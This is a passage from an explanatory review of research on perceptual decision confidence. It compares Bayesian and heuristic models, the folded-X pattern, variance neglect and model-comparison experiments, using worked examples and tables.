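If the choice provides evidence, people should judge their accuracy better when they rate their confidence after choosing than before. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people decided whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better when people gave them after the decision. Fleming and Daw's model also predicted lower confidence after the decision. Confidence was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

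Fleming and Daw showed that the folded X can arise in the standard model, in a model where new evidence arrives after the choice, and in their second-order model. Like evidence that arrives after the choice, a separate reading of the answer lowers confidence on errors as trials become easier, while a reading of difficulty raises it. If an observer has both readings, confidence on errors could fall or rise as trials become easier, depending on how precise each reading is.

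## Other computations that produce the same patterns

The last two sections showed that some Bayesian observers don't produce the folded X. The pattern also arises from several computations that never calculate a posterior probability, the simplest of which uses only the reading. Experimenters who find the pattern usually want to infer that the animal or person computed a posterior, but the pattern alone doesn't justify that inference.

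### The size of the reading

In the odour task with uniform stimuli and constant noise, Φ(|x|/σ) increases with |x|. An observer could therefore use |x| itself as confidence without calculating the probability, as in the evidence-strength model.

The table compares three such rules for σ = 1. One uses the size of x, another uses its square, and the third gives high confidence whenever the size of x exceeds 1.

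| Stimulus (s) | Mean size, correct | Mean size, errors | Mean square, correct | Mean square, errors | High confidence, correct | High confidence, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 | 2.29 | 0.47 | 59% | 14% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 | 5.11 | 0.25 | 86% | 6% |

All three show the folded X, and so does every other increasing function of |x|. Among errors, a reading that lies a distance t beyond the boundary has a frequency proportional to e^(−(t+s)²/2). Moving from a stimulus s₁ to an easier one, s₂, multiplies this frequency by a constant times

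e^(−(s₂ − s₁)t)

This factor shrinks as t grows, so a smaller share of the errors lies beyond any cut-off. The average of any increasing function of |x| therefore falls for errors. For correct answers the exponent has the opposite sign, and the average rises. The split between psychometric functions also remains, because sorting trials by |x| gives the same order as sorting them by any increasing function of |x|.

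Calibration and the average of 0.75 on neutral trials do depend on the function. If someone's confidence were Φ(2|x|), for example, it would average 0.85 on neutral trials. But researchers can use ratings and waiting times to test only the patterns that all the increasing functions share.

### Two totals in a race

Hangya and colleagues trace another rule for computing confidence to the psychologist Douglas Vickers, who described it in 1979. Two running totals of evidence grow until one reaches a bound, and confidence is the difference between the totals at that moment.

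A small race shows why this works. Suppose evidence arrives one unit at a time, each unit goes to one of the two totals, and the first total to reach three wins.

| Chance that a unit favours the right answer | Accuracy | Mean gap, correct answers | Mean gap, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 2.01 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 2.41 | 1.61 |

The winning total always ends at three, so the gap depends only on the losing total. On an error, the losing total is the one the stimulus favours. A stronger stimulus tends to bring that total closer to three, which narrows the gap.

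This observer only counts, but the gap between its counts works well as a substitute for the posterior. If every chance between 0 and 1 is equally common, the probability of being right is 0.94 after a 3–0 win, 0.81 after 3–1 and 0.66 after 3–2, and the gap ranks trials in the same order.

Some race models don't produce the folded X. In Kiani and colleagues' model, confidence also depends on decision time, so it rises with stimulus strength for both correct choices and errors, a pattern called the double increase.

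### A network that settles on an answer

Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco (2010), in *Decision-Making, Errors, and Confidence in the Brain*, simulated a choice at the level of single neurons. Their network has 400 excitatory neurons and 100 inhibitory neurons. Two groups of 40 excitatory neurons stand for the two answers. Neurons within a group excite one another strongly, and the groups compete through the inhibitory neurons.

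This is called an attractor network because its activity settles into one of a few stable states. Here, either group can end up firing at about 35 to 40 spikes a second while the other stays quiet, and the more active group represents the choice. Neurons fire at random moments, so the same input can lead to different choices.

When the two stimuli are equal, each neuron in both groups receives 32 extra input spikes a second. When they differ, neurons in one group might get 40 and those in the other 24. This input continues after the network has settled. The larger input goes to the winning group if the choice is correct, pushing its firing higher, and to the losing group if the choice is wrong. As the stimuli become easier to tell apart, the winning group's firing therefore rises on correct trials and falls on errors, roughly linearly in both cases.

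The network produces the folded X for a different reason than the standard model does. In the standard model, errors on easy trials come from readings that barely cross the boundary. In the network, the stimulus continues to provide input against a wrong choice after the neurons have settled on it. No part of the network computes the probability that the choice is correct.

Rolls and his colleagues then looked for the pattern in people who smelled two odours in turn and decided which was more pleasant. Brain activity, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), followed the folded X in several areas, including the medial prefrontal cortex and parts of the cingulate cortex. In the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, it instead followed how pleasant the odours were. That seems to conflict with the recordings from rats' orbitofrontal neurons, although fMRI averages over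 many neurons and could miss a signal that only some of them carry. People made decisions or rated the odours' pleasantness and intensity, not their own confidence, so only the pattern links the activity to confidence. If the model is right, the pattern would appear in any circuit of this kind that makes the choice, whether or not the rest of the brain uses it as confidence.

*Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* (Li and Wang, 2021) describes another design, which adds neurons outside the decision circuit. These neurons respond to how steeply the activity of the decision neurons rises, because their response fades when their input stops changing. In simulations, they reproduced typical features of confidence in people and animals.

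### One minus a p-value

Hangya and colleagues also simulated an alternative to the posterior probability. In each of ten million trials, the chooser got 20 measurements from each of two normal distributions and picked the distribution with the higher sample average. The true averages differed by up to 0.5. For each choice, the researchers ran a one-sided t-test and used 1 − p as confidence, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, if the true averages were equal.

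It rose with accuracy, showed the folded X, and predicted accuracy even among trials of equal difficulty. The same patterns appeared with a bootstrap test, which resamples the data instead of assuming a normal distribution, and with measurements from exponential distributions.

The agreement follows from the definition of the p-value. If the noise is known, the p-value for a reading x is the share of pure noise beyond |x|, so 1 − p equals Φ(|x|/σ), which is the posterior for uniform stimuli. The t-test estimates σ from the data, but with 20 measurements on each side this makes little difference.

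The posterior and 1 − p differ when the stimuli are not uniform, because a p-value does not depend on how common each stimulus is. In the experiment with two mixtures, a reading of 0.5σ gives 1 − p = 0.69 for the answer A. The posterior is 0.73 if the mixtures are equally common and 0.40 if four out of five are mostly B.

On neutral trials, p-values for the chosen side are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so 1 − p averages 0.75 in any experiment. When the mixtures run from −σ to +σ, the posterior averages only 0.66, so an average confidence of 0.75 would fit 1 − p better than the Bayesian definition.

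Hangya and colleagues present the simulations as a sign that their predictions are general, since Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics produce the same patterns. For the same reason, we can't tell from the patterns which kind of statistics a brain uses, if it uses either.

### What a folded X is worth as evidence

Suppose a researcher gives even odds to the Bayesian hypothesis and its rivals taken together. The Bayesian hypothesis makes the folded X certain in this experiment, and the rivals make it 80% likely. After finding the pattern, the probability of the Bayesian hypothesis is

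0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56

A researcher learns very little from observing a pattern that rival computations are also likely to produce. Suppose the researcher starts with a probability of 0.50 that confidence is the posterior probability of being correct, and that this hypothesis makes the pattern certain. If the rivals make the pattern only 10% likely, observing it raises the probability to 0.91. If the only rival is a rule that bases confidence on |x|, the distance of the evidence from the decision boundary, and the noise is fixed, then the pattern is certain under both hypotheses and the probability stays at 0.50.

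Testing more animals adds little evidence, because a rival computation that produces the folded X in one rat will generally produce it in the next. The 80% reflects uncertainty about which rival is true, so six rats with the pattern are not six independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent would wrongly raise the probability to 0.79. Finding the split psychometric functions as well adds little for the same reason.

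Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco (2016), in *Neural correlates of metacognition*, argue that a simple mechanism for estimating difficulty can produce the X pattern, and that an animal could solve both opt-out tasks and bets placed after a choice by learning associations between sensations and actions. They also report that a simple model of a choice among several options, in which opting out is just another response, can reproduce the neural activity recorded in an opt-out task. They conclude that success in these tasks cannot show whether an animal has metacognition, the ability to reflect on its own mental processes. They would prefer researchers to use better-defined concepts until someone finds a suitable task.

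However, an estimate of difficulty unrelated to the noise behind the choice would not give a folded X, so the estimate has to come from something like x. An animal that estimates difficulty from x has information about whether this particular choice was right, even if it has learned only to leave when x is small.

Kepecs and Mainen had defended a broader view of confidence four years earlier. They accept that behaviour gives only limited evidence about the mechanism, but they argue that elementary neural computations, available to a wide range of species, can generate confidence, so a simple mechanism is no reason to deny that an animal has it. According to Adler and Ma, they also argue that signatures shared by many algorithms can help someone searching the brain for any signal of confidence, whatever algorithm produces it.

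That is a good reason to use the folded X to choose which neurons to study in tasks where confidence should follow that pattern. It does not answer Insabato and his colleagues, who asked whether the animal reflects on its own thinking. It also does not help test the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, which is the claim that confidence is specifically the posterior probability of being correct.

### When confidence follows the chosen option

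Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a Bayesian computation as a shortcut. The main example comes from tasks that give a person separate evidence for each answer. In 2012, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman compared random fluctuations in a stimulus with people's responses. Choices depended on the evidence for both options, but confidence depended only on the evidence for the chosen option. Researchers call this the positive evidence bias, and many have interpreted it as a flaw in how people judge themselves.

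If confidence ignores the evidence for the rejected option, strengthening the evidence for both options should raise confidence without improving accuracy. Koizumi and colleagues tested this prediction by overlaying stripes tilted to the left and to the right and asking people which set had the higher contrast. With accuracy matched, people were more confident when both sets had high contrast.

Łuczak, O'Neill and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces*, show that a Bayesian observer can do the same. They assume that the observer considers k possible stimuli, although the experiment uses only two, and receives separate evidence xⱼ for each. The noise in each is 1, and m is the average evidence that a stimulus produces for its own category. If all k possibilities are equally common, the posterior for the chosen option, a, is

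c = e^(m xₐ) / Σ e^(m xⱼ)

The sum runs over all k possibilities. If m = 1 and the evidence is 2 for the chosen option and 1 for the rejected one, an observer who considers only these two has a confidence of 0.73. Adding 1 to both values doesn't change this confidence, because it depends only on the difference between them. An observer who also considers eight other stimuli, each with evidence of 0, has a confidence of 0.41, and adding 1 to the evidence for each of the two main options raises it to 0.57. The odds between these two options stay the same, but confidence rises because both become more probable relative to the other eight stimuli.

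Łuczak and her colleagues measured the bias by comparing how strongly confidence responds to a small change in the evidence for the chosen option, a, and for a rejected one, i. The ratio between the two effects is

1 + Σ e^(m(xⱼ − xᵢ))

where the sum covers every possibility except a and i. With two possibilities there is nothing to sum and the ratio is 1, so both kinds of evidence count equally. Each further possibility adds a positive term. If all the rejected possibilities have equal evidence, the ratio is k − 1, which is 9 for an observer who considers ten.

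They also trained artificial neural networks to recognise handwritten digits and to predict whether their own answers were right. Each network learned between two and ten different digits. For each network, they compared bright digits in strong visual noise with fainter digits in weaker noise, on which the network was equally accurate (55%). The networks were more confident about the brighter, noisier digits, and the difference grew with the number of digits they had learned.

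Whether this makes the bias rational depends on what people believe about the task. The observer applies Bayes' rule correctly but considers possibilities that the task excludes. Someone who knows that the stripes can only tilt left or right should give those possibilities a probability of zero, which returns confidence to 0.73. Łuczak and colleagues accept that the effect disappears if the observer can ignore the extra possibilities. In their simulations, considering them also makes confidence worse at separating right answers from errors, while accuracy stays the same.

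They suggest testing whether the bias grows when people are led to expect a wider variety of stimuli but the actual stimuli stay the same. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which the bias reversed when people had to report the lower-valued rather than the higher-valued of two items. A fixed distortion in the senses could hardly reverse with the instructions, so the goal of the task seems to matter. The reversal does not show that people had many other possibilities in mind.

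### Why confidence and accuracy come apart

Researchers disagree about how much there is to explain. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (2026) reviews well over 50 studies in which confidence was higher in one condition than in another, but accuracy was equal or lower. Rahnev doubts that people ignore the evidence for the rejected option at all.

One objection is that a rule basing confidence on the winning evidence alone always predicts the double-increase pattern. On an error, the evidence for the wrong answer must exceed the evidence for the right one, so it must be higher when the stimulus is stronger. Suppose the evidence for each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for the wrong answer averages 0. The winning evidence on errors then averages 0.56 when the right answer's average is 0, and 1.32 when it is 2. The average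 gap between the winning and losing evidence on errors falls from 1.13 to 0.64. A folded X therefore counts against this rule, and equally against a Bayesian observer who considers so many other possibilities that the rejected option hardly matters.

Rahnev also simulated a choice between two circles of dots. With 100 dots against 80, his simulated observer was right 83% of the time, and with 100 against 99 only 52% of the time. An observer who reported high confidence whenever the evidence for the chosen circle exceeded 110 did so on 27% of the easy trials and 43% of the hard ones. People, however, are more confident on the easier comparison. A rule based on the gap between the evidence for the two circles also produced high confidence more often on the easy trials (64%) than on the hard ones (48%).

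He favours variance neglect as the explanation for most of the studies, meaning that people do not allow enough for changes in their own noise. Suppose an observer reports high confidence whenever |x| exceeds 1. With s = 1 and σ = 1, accuracy is 84% and confidence is high on 52% of trials. If both s and σ double, accuracy stays the same, but confidence is high on 76% of trials. An observer who calculated Φ(|x|/σ) with the right σ would be equally confident in both conditions. The evidence-strength model and the Bayesian formula therefore differ clearly when noise changes, although no folded X at constant noise can separate them.

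Some of the most direct evidence comes from brain stimulation. A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident, and electrical stimulation of a motion-sensitive area did the same in monkeys. In both cases, the experimenters argued that the stimulation added noise.

Rahnev also relies on a test he ran with Shekhar on three kinds of artificial neural network. When the overall strength of the stimulus rose but accuracy was held constant, all three networks became more confident and their internal evidence became more variable. He concludes that the same mechanism is likely in people. That inference is uncertain because networks don't always behave like people. Xue and colleagues' networks, for example, showed a folded X for contrast, whereas people showed a double increase.

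Variance neglect does not explain every result either. Boldt and colleagues' participants were less confident about strong, varied colours than about weak, similar ones, the opposite of what variance neglect predicts. Confidence can also depart from the probability of being correct because of factors outside the evidence. People who were falsely led to believe during training that they were doing better than others were later more confident but no more accurate. People are also more confident after an easy trial, even if the next trial is a different task. And when people judged the brightness of moving dots, a wider spread of directions lowered their confidence, although direction was irrelevant to the answer.

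A Bayesian observer with mistaken beliefs would show some of these results. Someone who trusts false praise, for example, should believe that σ is small and be more confident at every reading. Khalvati and colleagues reproduced the effect of stimulus variability with a Bayesian model that has incomplete knowledge of the stimulus. Rahnev replies that this model works because it neglects variance, and that the neglect is therefore the more direct explanation. The first account is at Marr's computational level and the second at his algorithmic level, but they still lead to different predictions. A Bayesian observer who has the chance to learn how noisy each condition is should come to allow for the noise completely. In Rahnev's own experiments with added visual noise, people responded to large differences in noise but adjusted for only part of them.

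## Model comparisons in two-choice tasks

Ratings collected at constant noise cannot show whether confidence is based on the posterior probability or the size of the reading, because both rank the trials in the same order. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015) explain in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* that more data of the same kind cannot help, because every threshold on one quantity has an equivalent threshold on the other.

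To separate the size of a reading from the probability of being correct, an experiment needs trials in which the larger reading has the lower probability. Changing the noise is one way to get them. With a wide range of stimuli, a reading of 1 gives a confidence of 0.84 when the noise σ is 1, but a larger reading of 1.5 gives only 0.77 when σ is 2.

Experimenters can also distinguish the models by changing what the observer knows about the stimuli, because the same sensory reading then warrants different confidence, as it does for an observer who knows how difficult the task is.

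When rewards are unequal, two readings can be equally far from the point where the choice changes and still give different probabilities of being correct. In the experiment with two equally common mixtures at +σ and −σ, if a correct A earns three times as much as a correct B, the observer should answer A whenever the probability of A is above 0.25. This moves the switching point to x = −0.55σ. Readings of −0.5σ and −0.6σ are both 0.05σ from that point, but the first leads to the answer A with a confidence of 0.27, and the second to B with a confidence of 0.77.

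### Fitting and comparing models

A model of confidence with specific parameter values gives a probability for every possible response on every trial. The likelihood of those values is the product of the probabilities of the responses a person made. Researchers use a computer to search for the values that maximize the likelihood, usually by working with its logarithm.

A model with more parameters can fit better just by following accidents in the data. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, therefore charges for each one:

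AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the highest likelihood, and a lower score is better. If two models have the same number of parameters and their scores differ by 10, the data are about 150 times as probable under the better one. Cross-validation deals with the same problem by fitting each model to part of the data and scoring its predictions for the rest.

Researchers also need to know whether the comparison procedure can identify the correct model. In a model recovery test, they simulate data from each model and check that the procedure picks the model that produced the data.

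### Two readings instead of one

In the experiment by Aitchison and colleagues, 26 Oxford students each completed 480 trials. On each trial they saw two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had a higher contrast than the others, by one of four amounts. The students said which display contained it and rated their confidence on a six-step scale, then learned whether they had been right. Fifteen gave the choice and the rating together, and eleven chose first and rated afterwards.

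The observer in this task has a reading from each display. In the Difference model, confidence is the gap between the two readings. In the Max model, it is the reading from the chosen display alone, as in the positive evidence bias. In the Bayesian model, it is the probability of being correct, which depends on both readings in a more complicated way because the observer doesn't know how strong the target is.

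For example, suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1 and the target adds either 1 or 3, equally often. Readings of 1 and 0 then give a confidence of 0.75, while readings of 3 and 2 give 0.92. The gap is the same, but the larger readings suggest a strong target, and a gap of this size is better evidence of the target's location when the target is strong. Readings of 3 and 0 give 0.99, although the Max model assigns them the same confidence as 3 and 2.

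Among the students who rated their confidence after choosing, the Bayesian model was by far the most probable. Among those who chose and rated at the same time, the Bayesian model described about half and the Max model described the other half. The Difference model, which researchers had used most often, came last in both groups. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that reporting two things at once adds to the mental load and leads some people to use a simpler rule.

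This is the most direct support that a model comparison has given the Bayesian hypothesis, but it comes mainly from eleven people. Adler and Ma object in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* that the stimuli covered only a small part of the range of possible readings, where the models may predict nearly the same ratings. The experiment also varied the strength of the target but not its reliability, so it could not test whether people allow for changes in their own noise.

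### Categories that require knowing the noise

Adler and Ma varied stimulus reliability over six levels by changing either the contrast of striped patches or the elongation of ellipses. Eleven people sorted the stimuli by tilt and rated their confidence. Each completed 4,320 test trials over five sessions.

In Task A, the tilts in the two categories averaged −4° and +4°, each with a standard deviation of 5°. The log odds for the chosen category are

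2μ|x| / (σ² + 25), with μ = 4

A reading of 5° gives a confidence of 0.83 if the noise is negligible, 0.69 if σ is 5° and 0.58 if σ is 10°.

In Task B, both categories were centred on the horizontal, but one was narrow, with a standard deviation of 3°, and the other wide, with a standard deviation of 12°. Readings near the horizontal favour the narrow category. Noise spreads out the readings from that category, so the best place to switch answers moves further from the horizontal as noise increases. It is 5.2° away with negligible noise, 8.3° if σ is 5° and 12.6° if σ is 10°, so in this task the observer needs to know σ even to choose well.

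Adler and Ma mainly compared four rules. One ignores the noise and sets fixed boundaries on the reading. Another applies Bayes' rule. The other two, Lin and Quad, shift the boundaries between ratings with the noise level, σ, or its square, σ², respectively, without calculating a probability. Adler and Ma scored the rules by cross-validated log-likelihood, where a lead of 5 counts as very strong evidence.

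Summed over the eleven people, the Bayesian model scored 2,265 points better than the fixed-boundary model, which rules out the simplest evidence-strength model for these data. But Lin and Quad scored 1,398 and 1,167 points better than the Bayesian model, even after Adler and Ma had improved it by adding noise to the log odds. The Bayesian model was still 768 points behind Quad when it allowed people to be wrong about the spread of the categories, and 362 points behind when it allowed them to misjudge their own noise.

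The result also held in a second experiment with a different reporting method. People chose first and rated their confidence afterwards, with feedback on every trial, as in the version of Aitchison and colleagues' task that had favoured Bayes. Lin fit better by 396 points.

It is less clear what we can learn about the mind from Lin and Quad. Adler and Ma designed them to approximate the Bayesian boundaries, which are quadratic in σ in Task A. Quad can therefore come very close to the Bayesian rule in that task, but it is also flexible enough to depart from it. Cross-validation guards against favouring Quad merely for its flexibility, so people do depart from the Bayesian rule, but Quad may only describe how they do so, without explaining why. Adler and Ma also lean towards this reading, and treat the two rules as benchmarks for a better theory.

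People's choices, as well as their confidence ratings, depart from the Bayesian model. When Adler and Ma fitted only the choices in their main experiment, Lin fitted better than the Bayesian model by 595 points, so some of the misfit comes from how people categorised the stimuli. In a third experiment, in which people did only Task B, Quad and the Bayesian model fitted the choices about equally well. Quad fitted better by 1,361 points once the ratings were included, so the misfit in that experiment was mostly in confidence.

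### Comparing one decision with another

Rating scales have a maximum, so they reveal little about differences in confidence between decisions that are all nearly certain. Locke, Landy and Mamassian (2022), in *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence*, instead asked people to compare their decisions. Sixteen people judged whether the source of a small cloud of dots lay left or right of the centre of the screen, and after every two judgements they said which one they were more confident in. The cloud had two or five dots and one of three spreads, and the source had seven possible positions. People were right 91% of the time.

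Locke and colleagues fitted twelve models of three kinds. Some calculated the probability of being correct. Others used the estimated distance from the centre, either unscaled or divided by the observer's uncertainty. The last model was a heuristic that added up three visible cues: the cloud's position, the number of dots and their spread.

The heuristic fitted best for seven people, a scaled-distance model for another seven, and a probability model for two. On average, the heuristic's AIC was 11 points better than that of the better scaled-distance model, with a standard error of 27, so neither was clearly better. Models that did not divide the distance by the uncertainty fitted poorly, so the scaling mattered. In simulations, the comparison identified the correct model 92% of the time, so the differences between people are probably real.

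Locke and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the Bayesian confidence hypothesis. That seems right for half of the people, but for the seven whose confidence followed scaled distance, it depends on how the hypothesis is defined. Without noise in the report, |x|/σ and Φ(|x|/σ) rank every pair of decisions the same way, so someone who always prefers the choice with the larger scaled distance also prefers the one more likely to be correct.

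The models make different predictions only because they add noise to different quantities. Scaled distances of 3 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.9987 and 0.99997. A little noise would hide the difference between those probabilities but not between the distances. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the scale on which people represent confidence than about whether confidence tracks the posterior. In the simulations, a model that added noise to the log odds, which spread out probabilities near 1, behaved much like the scaled-distance model.

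A programming error made many sessions repeat exactly the same stimuli, up to five times, so Locke and colleagues could check how often people gave the same answer to the same pair. Of the 15 people with enough repeats, 14 answered more consistently than their best-fitting model predicted. Something the models treated as random noise was therefore consistent, so all twelve models leave out part of how people judged their confidence.

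### Telling people how hard the trial is

The experiments described so far asked people to handle several sources of uncertainty at once, which may make a Bayesian calculation too demanding. *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) tested the simplest case, with two stimuli and a known difficulty.

Let the readings have a noise of 1 and average +μ for one stimulus and −μ for the other. The distance between the two averages is d′ = 2μ, so an easy condition has a large d′. For an observer who knows the difficulty, the log odds of being correct after a reading x are 2μ|x|, or

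log odds = d′ × |x|

Suppose the observer's rating changes from 3 to 4 at some boundary. If the rating depends on the probability of being correct, the boundary is a fixed value of the log odds, t. The corresponding reading is t/d′, which moves inwards as the task gets easier. If the rating depends on evidence strength, the boundary is a fixed reading, b, and the log odds there are d′ × b, which grow as the task gets easier.

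The table shows this calculation for a Bayesian observer with t = 1 (a probability of 0.73) and an evidence-strength observer with b = 1.

| Condition (d′) | Bayesian observer: reading at the boundary | Evidence-strength observer: log odds at the boundary | Evidence-strength observer: probability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 (easy) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |

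An experimenter can recover both quantities from the responses by treating "right, with a rating of at least 4" as one answer and everything else as the other. The hit rate H is the proportion of right-tilted stimuli that receive the first answer, and the false-alarm rate F is the proportion of left-tilted stimuli that receive it. The boundary on the readings is −½(z(H) + z(F)), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Multiplying this boundary by d′ expresses it in log odds.

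Xue and colleagues used a change score to summarise how far each boundary moved. The score is the difference between the boundary's hard and easy values divided by their sum, ignoring the sign. In the table, the Bayesian observer scores 0.6 for the readings and 0 for the log odds, while the evidence-strength observer scores 0 for the readings and 0.6 for the log odds.

Twenty people took part in each of three experiments. They judged whether stripes in visual noise tilted left or right, at three contrasts, and gave their confidence as a percentage from 50 to 100. A points system rewarded them for stating accurate probabilities. The first experiment reused older data from people who could see the contrast but weren't told the difficulty. In the second, a cue before each trial showed how difficult it would be. In the third, the difficulty stayed the same for 120 trials at a time, and people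 got feedback after every trial.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per person | 2,800 | 750 | 720 |
| Change score, readings | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Change score, log odds | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Average AIC lead of the evidence-strength models | 2,122 | 591 | 361 |
| The same lead per 1,000 trials | 38 | 39 | 25 |

The boundaries moved much less on the scale of readings than on the scale of log odds, as the evidence-strength model predicts. Xue and colleagues also fitted eight versions of each model, with and without random lapses, noise in the boundaries, and equal boundaries for left and right. The evidence-strength model fit best in all eight comparisons in all three experiments.

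Experiment 1 produced the largest lead but is the weakest test of the Bayesian hypothesis. A Bayesian observer who doesn't know the difficulty gives the same reading the same confidence in every condition, so the hypothesis also predicts fixed boundaries in that case. The experiment therefore counts against the hypothesis only if people could judge the difficulty well from the contrast. The lead was smaller in experiment 2 mostly because it had fewer trials, as the last row of the table shows, so announcing the difficulty made little difference to the models' relative performance.

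Blocking the trials had a larger effect. Within each run of 120 trials in experiment 3, the average lead fell from 179 AIC points in the first half to 90 in the second. Over the whole experiment, the change score for the readings rose from 0.24 in the first half to 0.47 in the second, while the score for the log odds fell from 0.77 to 0.52. People seem to have been learning to use the difficulty, slowly and incompletely, and 720 trials may have been too few to show where the learning would have stopped.

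Pure evidence strength does not fit perfectly either. In experiments 2 and 3, the best Bayesian models came closer to the observed movement of the readings (scores of 0.14 and 0.18) than the best evidence-strength models did (0.06 and 0.10). They lost because they predicted almost no movement in the log odds.

Xue and colleagues measure readings in units of the noise, and note that their data cannot show whether people first divide the evidence by the noise. Someone who did so would also have fixed boundaries, and Φ(|x|/σ) is the correct probability for an observer who thinks that stimuli of any strength may occur. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people use everything the experimenter told them, but people may still allow for their noise while ignoring the information about which stimuli are possible.

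### Is confidence blind to prior information?

*Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, a conference presentation by Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026), tested that possibility directly. People judged whether a noisy visual stimulus was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from 45°, and reported high or low confidence. The stimuli had ten possible orientations and three noise levels. In some blocks of 120 trials, the orientations came from a uniform distribution, and in others only two orientations occurred. A cue indicated which kind of block it was.

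Both distributions are symmetrical, so the best choice still depends only on which side of 45° the reading falls on. But confidence should change a great deal. For a reading 0.5σ from the boundary, confidence should be 0.69 with a wide uniform distribution, 0.88 if the only possible stimuli lie 2σ from the boundary, and 0.62 if they lie 0.5σ from it.

People's choices were close to the Bayesian prediction, but they seemed not to take the distribution into account when judging their confidence. Gunniya Prakash and colleagues conclude that people use knowledge about the noise in perception to judge confidence and ignore informative regularities in the world. This would also explain Xue and colleagues' results, since a stated difficulty, like the distribution, is information about which stimuli can occur.

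This evidence is preliminary, and the conference abstract reports neither the number of people nor the size of the effect. Another drawback is that the distribution should not affect the choices, so good choices are not evidence that people had learned it. Gunniya Prakash and colleagues say that their participants knew the statistics of the task well, but people could know that a block contains two orientations without having learned what readings they produce.

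Other work suggests that confidence reflects some kinds of expectation. The usual Bayesian account assumes that a single posterior, which combines the prior with the evidence, determines both choice and confidence. *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* (2023) challenges this assumption, as its title indicates. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* (2025) reports that confidence is biased towards evidence that agrees with long-standing expectations. Expectations built up over a lifetime of seeing may affect confidence in ways that a cue at the start of a block cannot.

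People can also correct for distortions they know about in their own perception. *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion* (2023) describes an experiment in which adaptation to one stimulus shifted how people perceived the next. The results supported a Bayesian model in which the observer knows about this shift and corrects for it. This fits the idea that people use knowledge about their senses more readily than knowledge about how the experimenter chose the stimuli.

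### Evidence discounted by time

All the models so far treat the evidence as fixed. When evidence builds up over time, Bayes' rule makes a further prediction, which fits the data better than its earlier ones.

Calder-Travis and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*, start from the drift diffusion model, a standard account of choices and response times. In the model, the observer keeps a running total of the difference in evidence between two options and decides when it reaches a threshold. The total is the same at every decision, as in Drugowitsch and colleagues' simulation, so differences in confidence must come from the time taken to decide or from evidence added to the total after the decision.

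Suppose the total, X, grows on average by m per second in the direction of the right answer, and noise adds a variance of σ² per second. Suppose also that the observer thinks the rate of growth differs from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of v. After t seconds the total has an average of +mt or −mt, depending on the right answer, and a variance of σ²t + v²t². For a total that favours the chosen answer by X, the log odds of being correct are therefore

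2mX / (σ² + v²t)

The same total evidence supports less confidence if it took longer to collect, because slow growth is a sign that the evidence on this trial is poor. If v is zero, the observer already knows how good the evidence is, and time makes no difference. Calder-Travis and colleagues use an equivalent formula from *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks*, X / (1 − γ + γt), in which γ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly time reduces the result.

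The analysis used data from 48 people, who judged which of two flickering arrays had more dots on average and then rated their confidence. In half the blocks people answered when they were ready, and in the other half the experimenters decided when the dots disappeared. The average difference between the arrays was always 90 dots.

When people chose when to respond, their confidence fell clearly with response time. When the experimenters chose, confidence hardly changed with time, although people were collecting more evidence and becoming more accurate. A single discount can produce both results. With γ = 0.8 and decisions at 1, 2 and 4 seconds, the formula gives 10, 5.6 and 2.9 if the observer always stops at a total of 10. If the total instead grows by 10 every second until the experimenter stops it, the formula gives 10, 11.1 and 11.8, which is almost flat.

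Calder-Travis and colleagues compared how well ten versions of the diffusion model predicted individual confidence ratings. The versions with a Bayesian discount of adjustable size predicted them best, and the simplest of these described an estimated 77% of the population. When people chose when to respond, evidence from before the decision affected confidence less than evidence from roughly the last 0.3 seconds, which arrived too late to affect the choice. The researchers had preregistered this prediction.

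However, the result supports a Bayesian formula combined with a false belief about how much trials vary. The average strength of the evidence never changed in this task, and in the best-fitting model the quality of people's processing did not vary between trials either. An observer who knew this would not discount for time at all, and versions of the model in which people knew the true variability fitted worse. Calder-Travis and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish their Bayesian account from a sophisticated rule of thumb that gives similar answers. The non-Bayesian models they tested had no time discount, so the comparison showed that people discount for time but could not establish the reason.

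### Incomplete knowledge

Khalvati and colleagues build a similar discount into the Bayesian model that they applied to two monkeys' sure bets, this time in a task where difficulty really did vary. Their observer expects strengths to follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of σ₀, because weak motion was common, and it uses its own estimate, σ_z, of the noise in each momentary observation. After t observations that add up to Z, the probability of being correct is

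Φ( (|Z| / σ_z²) / √(t/σ_z² + 1/σ₀²) )

When both standard deviations are 1, a total of 3 gives a confidence of 0.93 after 3 observations, 0.84 after 8 and 0.77 after 15.

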